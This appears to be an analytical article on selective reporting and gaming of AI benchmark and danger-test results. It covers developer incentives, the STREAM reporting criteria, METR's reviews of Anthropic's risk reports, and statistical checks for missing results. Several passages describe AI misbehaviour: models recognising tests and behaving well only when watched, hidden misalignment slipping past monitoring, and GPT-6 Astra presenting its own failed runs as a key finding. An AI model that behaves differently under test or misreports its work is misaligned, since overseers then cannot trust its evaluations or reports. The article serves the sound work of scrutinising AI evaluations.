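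The correction can also be too large when the best model is clearly ahead. In the two-model simulation with true scores of 50% and 60%, the winner's score was barely inflated, but the method still subtracted 0.18 points. The right number of tasks to draw depends on how close the models are, which is unknown in advance. Xu and colleagues fixed their rule for choosing this number before seeing the results, and on all 14 benchmarks it gave the smallest correction of the six sample sizes they tried. Drawing only 12 tasks at a time would raise the SWE-bench Verified correction from 1.12 points to 1.91. The published correction is therefore more likely to be too small than too large if the leading entries are nearly equal.

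### Results that never reached the leaderboard

The correction accounts only for luck among the entries in the table. Suppose a developer privately tests 20 versions, each with a true score of 79%, on a 500-task benchmark and submits the best. That score will be about 3.4 points too high on average if the errors are independent, or 2.4 if half of the variance is shared. The other 19 versions are missing from the leaderboard, so the correction can't measure the luck involved in picking the best of the 20. It might subtract about a point for selection among the public entries, but the inflation from private testing would remain.

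An outsider would need to know how many versions the developer tested to also correct for its private choice of which one to submit. The public table doesn't show whether a developer tested one version or 20, and the submitted scores can be identical either way. Each version's results on each task would help even more, because they show how much of the luck the versions shared and whether some were really better.

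The method also can't detect contamination. If a model has memorised the solutions to 30 tasks, those successes will appear in the random draws just as they do in the full benchmark, so comparing the two won't reveal them. Nor will it reveal faulty tests that accept wrong solutions. Xu and colleagues also keep each recorded answer fixed, so their estimate leaves out chance differences between runs of the same model. A developer can benefit from those differences by running one model ten times and submitting the best run.

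## What changes when the test measures danger?

Developers also test whether a model could do serious harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by breaking into a company's network. A low score on such a test suggests the model is safe to release. A developer that wants to look good therefore has a reason to use weak test settings and report its lowest result, the opposite of what it would do on a maths or coding benchmark.

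### When a low score flatters

Suppose a developer runs a 200-item test of dangerous knowledge under five equally good settings, and the model's true score is 50%. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the five results will be about 4 points too low on average. Reporting the best result makes a model look better than it is on an ordinary benchmark, but it is the cautious choice on a danger test because an attacker would also use whichever setting works best.

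Weak settings can lower a score much more than chance does. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by as much as 80 points. If the scaffold made a similar difference on a hacking test, a developer that used only the weaker one would conclude that a very capable model was harmless.

Faults in a benchmark also have different consequences when the test measures danger. Contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which at least errs on the side of caution, but faulty items make it look safer. If no model can pass 15% of the items, the highest possible score is 85%, and a developer that plans to raise the alarm at 90% will never do so.

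Safeguards, such as filters and training to refuse dangerous requests, also affect scores. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's items and its safeguards block nine requests in ten. The developer can truthfully report a score of about 6%, but anyone who gets round the safeguards has a model that scores 60%. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists reporting only the results with safeguards as a form of selective disclosure. Reporting only the results without them would exaggerate the danger from the public version, so readers ideally need both.

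Developers don't always want a low score, though. A model that is good at finding software flaws is useful to security teams, so a developer may advertise that ability in an announcement while reporting it as a risk in a system card. OpenAI included GPT-6 Astra's 100% on ExploitBench in its release announcement.

### Tests of safe behaviour

Other safety tests measure how a model behaves, for example whether it refuses harmful requests or stays within its instructions. A high score on these tests makes the developer look good, as on ordinary benchmarks, and the model may also distort the results if it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

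Suppose a model misbehaves on 2% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of test items as tests and behaves well on all of those. Its failure rate in testing will be 0.2%, and a 200-item test will show no failures about two-thirds of the time. If the model couldn't recognise tests, that would happen less than 2% of the time.

Training can have a similar effect. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, points out that outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer's training made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the developer's alignment benchmarks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra adds that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control.

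### The argument from inability

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose any model able to carry out a certain attack could also solve a simpler exercise. If a model fails the exercise under strong settings, it can't carry out the attack. If it passes, it may still be unable to carry out the attack, but the developer can no longer use the exercise to show that.

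When an ordinary benchmark saturates, buyers lose a way to compare models, but a developer whose model saturates a danger test can no longer use that test to argue that the model is safe. The developer has to rely on something else, such as safeguards, monitoring or evidence that the model is unlikely to attempt harm.

Anthropic ran into this problem in February 2026, when it argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were already saturated, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Even if all 16 had answered that the model couldn't do the work, about a fifth of all staff might have thought otherwise. Employees can also be wrong about what a model can do.

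METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. It criticised the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field.

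In June, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR (2026) still judged the model unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on the trend across earlier models, a little extra information from Anthropic, and mistakes it had seen, such as poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. This is reasonable evidence, but it depends much more on the evaluator's judgement than a failed test does.

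*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, says that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated by August. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction. The post also describes a weakness of relying on safeguards, which have to keep working after testing ends. Anthropic disclosed that it had earlier failed to notice an eleven-month gap in the coverage of a safety classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content.

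OpenAI's rules define a "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability, at which a model can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal. Before releasing its first Astra model, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. Treating an inconclusive result as a warning is sensible because it gives a developer that believes its model is harmless a reason to build a harder test.

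### Zero Energy

Even governments need time to build harder tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on one of them, a small, weakly defended company network. A newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model later succeeded on that range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on AISI's other range, which no model had solved before. AISI noted that an estimate of a model's abilities may become outdated even if no new model is released.

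AISI then built a series of harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build. It has stronger security than the April range and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

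| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs mean that the true success rate is probably at least 78%. The runs can't show how much harder a network the model could have broken into. The success rates also don't separate the two models, but time and cost still do. The newer model needed a little over a third of the older model's time, although a median from about a dozen runs is only rough.

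The test also doesn't show how dangerous the public versions are. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. AISI says the results support OpenAI's view that both models have reached the "Critical" level, but a network with active defenders would probably be a harder test.

Some testers try to keep room at the top by including several levels of difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates on FrontierCyber, a test that uses real software and hardware:

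| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the "Hard" challenges than on the "Medium" ones, so the labels don't match what is hard for AI. The zeros at the top level offer some reassurance, but how much depends on the number of attempts. After 30 independent failures, for example, a model's true success rate could still be almost 10%.

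Passing a test also doesn't prove that a model is dangerous in practice. David Slater, co-founder of the AI red-teaming company Armadin, said the company's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. But he told Axios that these tests measure only the most basic abilities and are far from measuring whether a system could do something dangerous in a real environment (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026).

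### STREAM

Whether a low score is reassuring depends on details that developers often leave out. McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, with 28 criteria in six groups. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society before proposing it. The last column of this table gives an example of what a developer could hide by omitting the information.

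| Group | What developers should report | What an omission could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The danger the test concerns, the results that would raise or rule out concern, and an example item | A test that has little to do with the danger |
| Construction and grading | Number and type of items, scoring, quality checks and graders | Faulty items or unreliable grading |
| Elicitation (getting the model to do its best) | Exact model version, active safeguards, and methods used | Weak settings or a safeguarded version |
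| Performance | Average or maximum score, uncertainty, number of runs, and results under other conditions | A low result picked from several |
| Baseline | Human scores or another suitable comparison | A score that is already above the experts' |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have changed it, forecasts, time allowed for review, and disagreements | A conclusion that no result could have changed |

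*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), by three of STREAM's creators, then used STREAM to grade the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three graded each criterion independently, and all three then settled any disagreements. They also sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

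| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Open-ended questions about laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions about biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4 | Its best-documented test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its two best-documented tests | 5 of 19 |

(The totals differ because some criteria don't apply to every test.)

Reed and colleagues tracked 23 criteria across the reports. Eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met by any. No report included an example question, a full account of how the testers got the model to do its best, or a concrete statement of which results would have led to a different conclusion. Anthropic did publish a threshold for each test, but not how the results would combine to set the risk level.

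The o3 report shows how a test format can hide an increase in a dangerous ability. On a virology troubleshooting test, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% when OpenAI asked them to choose one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which made the test, later used a harder format that required them to find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%.

Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have been saturated. But 59% is well below 100%, so "stagnated" may be a better description unless many items were faulty. Chance could also have hidden a small difference. OpenAI disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out, so there is no sign that OpenAI chose the easier format to make o3 look safer.

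Google left out human experts' scores, which made its results hard to interpret. When Reed and colleagues added them, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. The experts had faced a harder format on the virology test, so that comparison is biased in the model's favour. Although Google omitted the expert scores, it alone gave labelled confidence intervals for the virology test.

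The grades probably overstate how good reporting was across the industry in early 2025, because Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports. Some other companies had published little or nothing on these tests. The researchers also think that reporting has become more detailed over time, so the grades may not reflect current practice.

STREAM measures how well a developer describes a test, so a weak test described in full could get a high grade. It also applies only to the tests in a report, so leaving out a worrying test wouldn't lower the grade.

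### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outside reviewers can sometimes see evidence that the public can't. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. The three METR researchers worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's publication review.

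Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in many cases. METR's best guess was also that the overall risk was low, but it based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the safeguards and alignment training.

METR's agreement therefore depended on the kind of argument that stops working as models improve. If the next models are much more capable, Anthropic will need better evidence about safeguards and alignment to reach the same conclusion. Jurkovic and colleagues considered the existing evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

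They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is a serious criticism, because a finding of low risk means little if the methods would have produced it even if the risk were higher. Suppose the methods produce a finding of low risk 90% of the time when the risk is low, and 60% of the time when it is higher. A reader who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the risk was higher should still think there is a 14% chance after reading the finding.

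The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have had too favourable an impression of the monitoring, whatever Anthropic's reasons for withholding the examples.

### Security or convenience?

Developers have good reasons to withhold some evidence about danger. A test question about a pathogen may contain information useful to an attacker, and so may a detailed description of how testers got a model to perform at its best. Examples of what monitoring missed could help someone evade it. Publishing test items can also contaminate the training data of future models.

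These reasons justify some omissions better than others. Security can justify removing a pathogen's name from an example question, but it hardly explains why a developer doesn't report the number of items and test runs or the experts' scores. If one company has published a detail without apparent harm, another needs a more specific reason to keep the same detail secret.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving details that really are sensitive to an independent organisation, such as a government AI institute, and printing its statement in the model report. METR does something similar when it tells readers whether withheld material affected its conclusions. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

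A statement like this is much less helpful when most of the important evidence is missing. By November, METR had much closer access to Anthropic and was studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

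That aim could reduce risk by slowing a race between companies, but it also protects Anthropic's lead. Both motives would lead to many of the same redactions, so readers can't tell from the explanation alone which motive was behind them. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes its absence a bigger problem. Cotra argues that outside scientists should be able to form their own views from the evidence and judge whether the evaluators did a good job, but here they largely have to trust METR.

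Anthropic does publish some unflattering information. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, discusses sections of the August report about training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production training run and about unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. These disclosures are evidence that Anthropic doesn't withhold everything that makes it look bad, but they don't show how much remains unpublished.

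One difference between the public and private versions is harder to explain by security. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was a speedup factor just below 2. It also reports that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

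The public wording was not false, since it matched Anthropic's best estimate. But the uncertainty mattered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, yet finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Saying that the factor might be above 2 would not have helped an attacker and would have told rivals very little.

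## Can outsiders detect selective reporting?

METR could compare Anthropic's public risk report with the internal one, but most readers have only the scores a developer chose to publish. Outsiders can still repeat the published tests, check whether a model's scores fit its results elsewhere, look for statistical signs that results are missing, or obtain some of the missing results.

### Repeating the published tests

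Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own runs for eight developers. For each developer, it used the best-performing model from 2023 to 2025 among those it had tested.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Epoch AI's standard error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 | −0.2 |
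| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 | −2.7 |

Epoch AI treated its own score as the true one and tested whether the published score differed from it by more than chance would readily explain. The smallest p-value was 0.32, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. It also found no evidence that developers had raised their scores by majority voting.

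Mistral hadn't published a score of its own, so its figure came from an outside evaluator whose results the company endorsed. The other seven published scores average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's, and six of them are higher. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight, so this is only weak evidence of inflation. Slightly better prompts, or picking the best of a few runs, could also add a point.

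Given these standard errors, the comparison could only have caught published scores that were off by about 4 to 6 points or more. The standard errors also allow for luck in which questions the test contains, even though Epoch AI and the developers used the same 198 questions. If Epoch AI averaged 16 runs of GPT-5, as it does for most models, and OpenAI reported a single run, a gap of about 3 points would have been suspicious, but the threshold was 4.3 points under Epoch AI's method. GPT-5's actual gap of 1.2 points is below both thresholds.

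The table also has only one model per developer. Anthropic's is Claude Opus 4.1, so the table leaves out the largest known exception, a 10-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPQA Diamond is also one of the easier benchmarks to repeat. On FrontierMath, where the scaffold and computing budget matter much more, OpenAI and Epoch AI got very different scores for o3.

Rerunning the published tests also can't reveal the scores a developer left out. Outsiders would learn more about selective reporting by running the tests missing from the announcement.

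### One scale for many benchmarks

If a developer publishes only flattering results, its models may look better on the tests it reports than on others. To check this, outsiders need to compare scores from different tests, which the scale built by Ho and colleagues lets them do. It gives a model with capability *C* an expected score of σ( *α* ( *C* − *D* ) ) on a benchmark with difficulty *D* and slope *α*, where σ is again the logistic function. *C* and *D* affect the expected score only through their difference, so the scale needed a fixed point, and they gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They included only models with at least four scores.

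The scale can compare two models that share no test. Suppose tests X and Y both have a slope of 2, and X has a difficulty of 1. Model A took only X, model B took only Y, and a third model took both.

| Model | Score on X | Score on Y | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | Not tested | 1.69 |
| Linking model | 88% | 50% | 2.00 |
| B | Not tested | 60% | 2.20 |

The linking model's 88% on X implies a capability of 2. A model is expected to score 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty, so Y also has a difficulty of 2. Model B's estimated capability is therefore about half a unit higher than A's, even though B's score is lower. Ho and colleagues estimate that the leading models improve by 0.55 units a year, so the gap is almost a year of progress. Model A would be expected to score about 35% on Y.

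Suppose a model has a capability of 2, and its developer tests it on four benchmarks, each with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2. Its scores are 60%, 55%, 45% and 40%. With all four scores, the scale correctly puts the model at 2.00. If the developer publishes only the best two, the estimate rises to 2.15, a difference equivalent to about three months of progress. The method can't correct for this, because it treats a withheld score like a test that nobody ran.

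If every developer is equally selective, the high scores can make the benchmarks appear easier in the fit, and the models' ranking may hardly change. The ranking becomes misleading when some developers are more selective than others.

The scale itself also involves some selection. When Ho and colleagues had several scores for a model on one benchmark, from different test settings, they used the highest. A model tested in more settings therefore has more chances at a lucky score.

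Many gaps in the data have nothing to do with developers. Epoch AI ran five of the benchmarks itself, and in a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* it says that it prioritizes the leading models, so its coverage of smaller ones is less complete. Ho and colleagues tested how much gaps matter by dropping benchmarks at random 100 times. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with all the data. But a developer that hides bad results isn't dropping them at random, so this check provides little evidence about selective reporting.

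An outsider could also use the scale to predict a missing score. When Ho and colleagues tested such predictions on scores left out of the fit, the typical error was about 10 percentage points. If the scale predicts 70% for a missing result, the true score could easily be 60% or 80%. Leading models are often only a few points apart, so the prediction can't show whether the developer was hiding a score lower than a competitor's.

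### A test for gaming

Ho and colleagues also used the scale to look for signs that developers optimise for particular benchmarks or report their scores selectively. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading developers had publicly reported a score on it. They compared nine optimized-for benchmarks with ten others, using only benchmarks from 2024 or later to keep the difficulty similar.

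They estimated each model's capability separately from the two groups. They put one benchmark in both groups to give the estimates a common fixed point, and repeated the analysis with each benchmark in that role. On average, estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for benchmarks.

To see whether chance could explain the difference, they randomly split the benchmarks into two groups 100 times for each anchor and measured the difference each time. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22. They concluded that the results give no statistically significant evidence that developers optimise for benchmarks or report scores strategically.

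An effect of 0.12 units would still matter if it were real. At Ho and colleagues' rate of 0.55 units a year, it equals about two and a half months of progress, although they call it a sixth of a year (two months). On a benchmark with a slope of 2, it would raise a score from 50% to 56%. The ten most capable models in the data were within about 0.2 units of each other, so a 0.12-unit advantage for only some developers could change the ranking considerably.

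The test also had little statistical power. An average p-value of 0.22 suggests that random splits typically produce differences of about 0.10 to 0.16 units, depending on whether the p-values are two-sided or one-sided. A real effect would have to be around 0.3 to 0.4 units, or six to eight months of progress, for the test to detect it 80% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with no gaming or with gaming that raised scores by the equivalent of several months of progress.

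The definition of "optimized-for" makes a real effect harder to find. If Mistral reported a benchmark once, the benchmark also counts as optimized-for in the analysis of OpenAI's models. A developer can also report a score without having trained for the test. Mixing affected and unaffected results tends to shrink the measured difference.

A bigger weakness is that the method can miss inflation that all the models share. If every model gets the same boost on a benchmark, the fit can account for it by lowering the benchmark's estimated difficulty and leaving the models' estimated capabilities unchanged. The fit's mild penalty on large values might keep it from absorbing all of the boost. The test is therefore better at detecting inflation that varies between models.

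It is also a better test of optimisation than of withheld scores. Going by the release dates, the nine optimised-for benchmarks include FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified and a mock version of the AIME maths contest. Epoch AI runs all three itself, so a developer can train for them but can't withhold Epoch AI's scores.

Even a significant difference wouldn't prove gaming. The optimized-for benchmarks lean towards coding, maths and computer use, while the pool of other benchmarks includes video games and creative writing. Developers may work harder on coding because customers pay for it.

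A sharper test would compare a single developer's models on benchmarks the company reported and benchmarks it never reported, using other companies' models to estimate the difficulty of both. If the developer's scores on the reported benchmarks had a boost that other companies' scores lacked, its models would appear more capable on those benchmarks than on the unreported ones. Ho and colleagues' approach could support such a test, but it would need many more independent scores.

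Google DeepMind funded the paper and two of its researchers are co-authors, so one of the eight developers had a stake in the result. The code is public, so others can repeat the analysis.

### Funnel plots, p-values and selection models

Researchers in medicine and the social sciences have long had to deal with unpublished results. They have developed several ways to check whether a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, is missing unfavourable ones.

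A funnel plot shows each study's result against its precision. Small studies are noisy, so their results should scatter widely on both sides of the average, while large studies should lie close to it. If researchers didn't publish small studies with disappointing results, one side of the funnel will be emptier than the other.

Something similar could happen with benchmarks. Suppose two models both have a true score of 90% on every test, and a developer publishes only the tests on which its model scored higher. If the errors are independent, the average published lead will be about 6.2 points on a 30-item test, 2.4 points on a 200-item test and 0.3 points on a 12,032-item test. Published leads that shrink as tests get larger would therefore be a warning sign of selective reporting.

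Funnel plots are hard to apply to benchmarks because they assume that the studies measure roughly the same thing, and benchmarks measure different abilities. A small test may show a large lead because its tasks are new and difficult, and one model really is better at them. Developers also rarely publish standard errors. An outsider can estimate one from the number of items if each answer is either right or wrong, but not if the test uses partial credit or the items are related.

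Outsiders can also check the distribution of p-values. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no true difference. P-hacking means trying different analyses and reporting the one with the most favourable p-value. Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2021), in *Detecting p-hacking*, prove that for many standard tests, without p-hacking or selective publication, larger p-values are never more common than smaller ones, whatever the true effects are. An unexplained pile-up just below 0.05 is therefore a sign that researchers kept trying analyses until they reached that threshold.

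A researcher who always reports the smallest of several p-values leaves no pile-up just below 0.05. If five independent comparisons involve no real differences, the smallest p-value will be below 0.05 about 23% of the time. The distribution of reported results still falls smoothly as p-values rise from zero, much as it would if some of the effects were real. Elliott and his co-authors also derived upper limits on how common small p-values can be, which can be used to detect some of these cases.

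*The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich, 2024) found that tests for p-hacking can have quite low power. They are better at detecting researchers who stop once a result reaches the significance threshold than researchers who pick their best result. A developer that chooses its most flattering benchmarks is more like the second group. These tests also need large collections of p-values, while a launch table has a few dozen rows at most and usually no p-values.

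The best rival's score is the closest thing a benchmark result has to a publication threshold. An outsider could compare how many narrow wins and narrow losses a developer publishes, since one that hides losses should publish far more narrow wins. Economists use a similar method, called a caliper test, but the 2024 paper leaves it out because real effects can also make results bunch just above a cutoff. OpenAI's coding table for GPT-6 Astra included three narrow losses, so OpenAI had no strict rule of publishing only wins.

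Selection models try to correct for unpublished results. They assume a relationship between a study's result and its chance of being published, then use it to estimate what the full set of results would look like. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, applied one to studies that use machine learning to diagnose brain disorders. Published accuracy in several of these fields fell as the number of patients rose. More training data shouldn't make a properly built model less accurate, so they suspected that the models in small studies were overfitted, or that small studies were published only when their accuracy was high.

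Their model assumes that teams publish only results above some accuracy threshold, which may depend on the size of the study. It also allows for overfitting, which inflates accuracy most in small studies. From the published results, it estimates the accuracy that models would approach with unlimited data. The method recovered the true curve closely in simulations. For three disorders, Saidi and colleagues also compared their estimates with large studies that the model hadn't used:

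| Disorder, diagnosed from brain scans | Corrected estimate (95% interval) | Accuracy in a large study | Sample size of the large study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84–96%) | 91% | 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70–81%) | 80% | 1,100 |
| Autism | 87% (80–93%) | 75% | 1,026 |

The corrected estimates for Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia agree with the results of the large studies, but the autism estimate is 12 points higher than the large study's result. That study may have included harder cases, or the model may not have removed enough of the bias. Three comparisons are too few to tell how often the correction works.

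Selection models suit a field in which dozens of teams work on the same problem with different amounts of data. But a benchmark table contains one result from each of many different tests, so there is no common curve to estimate. Developers also leave out results for several reasons, such as cost, saturation and refusals, and a single accuracy threshold doesn't account for all of them. A selection model would still produce a corrected score, but the score would depend mostly on the model's assumptions.

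### Do bad results go missing more often?

Researchers can also look for selection by testing whether bad results go missing more often than good ones. To do this, they need some information about the cases where results are missing.

Outside AI benchmarking, *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (Manso, Fu and Thompson, 2026) collected 2,507 comparisons between methods of scientific analysis, including neural networks, traditional statistics and simulations, from 268 papers. The papers gave numbers for performance in 87% of the comparisons but for computing cost in only 45%. This raised the worry that authors reported computing cost mainly when it made AI look good.

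Manso and colleagues sorted the 1,122 comparisons in which AI replaced an older method by whether AI performed better and whether the paper gave a numerical cost. Papers gave cost figures almost equally often whether or not AI performed better (chi-squared 0.055, p = 0.81). If the comparisons were independent, the chi-squared test would probably have detected a difference of about nine percentage points.

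However, the test checked whether cost reporting depended on a model's performance, when the worry was that it depended on the cost itself. An author could report costs equally often for accurate and inaccurate models but still omit them whenever the model was expensive. Manso and colleagues could have tested this directly, because they recorded whether AI was cheaper or more expensive in every comparison, sometimes from the authors' descriptions.

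The published totals allow a rough check. When AI replaced simulations, it was cheaper in about 86% of comparisons, and 46% had numerical costs. When it replaced traditional statistics, it was more expensive in about 83% of comparisons, and only 36% had numerical costs. If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce a gap this large only about 0.2% of the time.

So authors seem to have given cost figures more often where AI tends to be cheap. That could be selective reporting, but it could also be a difference in habits, since people who replace slow simulations want to know how much time they saved. The evidence is also weaker than the 0.2% suggests, because each paper supplied about nine comparisons on average, so they aren't independent. Still, the check shows that finding no selection on performance doesn't rule out selection on cost.

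The same design could work for AI benchmarks if an independent tester ran a fixed set of tests on every new model, including tests that the developer left out. Suppose the tester collects 100 results over several launches and calls a result disappointing if the new model is behind the best rival available at the time. The counts might look like this:

| Result | In the developer's announcement | Left out |
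|---|---|---|
| Disappointing | 12 | 18 |
| Not disappointing | 49 | 21 |

Here the developer published 40% of the disappointing results and 70% of the others. If it behaved the same way in every launch, a test using 100 results would detect the difference about 80% of the time. With 20 results, roughly the number from one launch, the test would detect it only about 25% of the time. A test of this kind therefore needs results from several of a developer's launches.

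The tester should define "disappointing" before looking at what the developer published. Otherwise it could choose the definition that makes the developer look worst, which would be another form of selective reporting. It should also exclude benchmarks that came out too late for the developer to use.

Even if bad results are more likely to be missing, that wouldn't prove that the developer meant to hide anything. If expensive tests tend to be harder, a developer that skips them to save money will leave out more disappointing results without looking at any scores. The tester can reduce this problem by comparing tests of similar cost and checking separately for other innocent reasons why results are missing, such as refusals.

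A developer might also skip a test, rather than run it and withhold the result, because an early version of the model did badly on a similar one. The public would miss a disappointing result either way, and only the developer's internal records could show which had happened.

This design is the most direct of the four because it uses actual missing results. Its main limitation is that independent testers can't run models a developer hasn't released to them. They may also use different settings from the developer's. If a tester's scaffold suits one company's models poorly, that company will seem to have hidden more bad results than it did.

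### The index and real work

Epoch AI now publishes an updated version of the common scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Overview* says the index combines 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index gives a 90% interval for each model and leaves out models with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. The intervals account for noise in the scores, but not for scores that may be missing because they were bad.

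Small biases matter on this index because the leading models have close scores. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra came out, it scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. The 0.12 units from the gaming test correspond to roughly three points on the index, more than the two-point gap between the models.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.1 had a score of 166 by late October. The model was the same, so its score must have moved two points because of new benchmark results or a change in the calculation.

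The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led on maths but was three points behind Fable 5.1 on software engineering. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a separate cybersecurity index. Being unusually good or bad at cybersecurity would barely change a model's place in the general ranking.

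In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Its staff judged the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The score is the share of a task's requirements that the model met, and only 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand over the task. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

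A score of 65% doesn't mean a model could do 65% of the work. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A colleague would have to notice the mistake and redo the experiment.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for employees.

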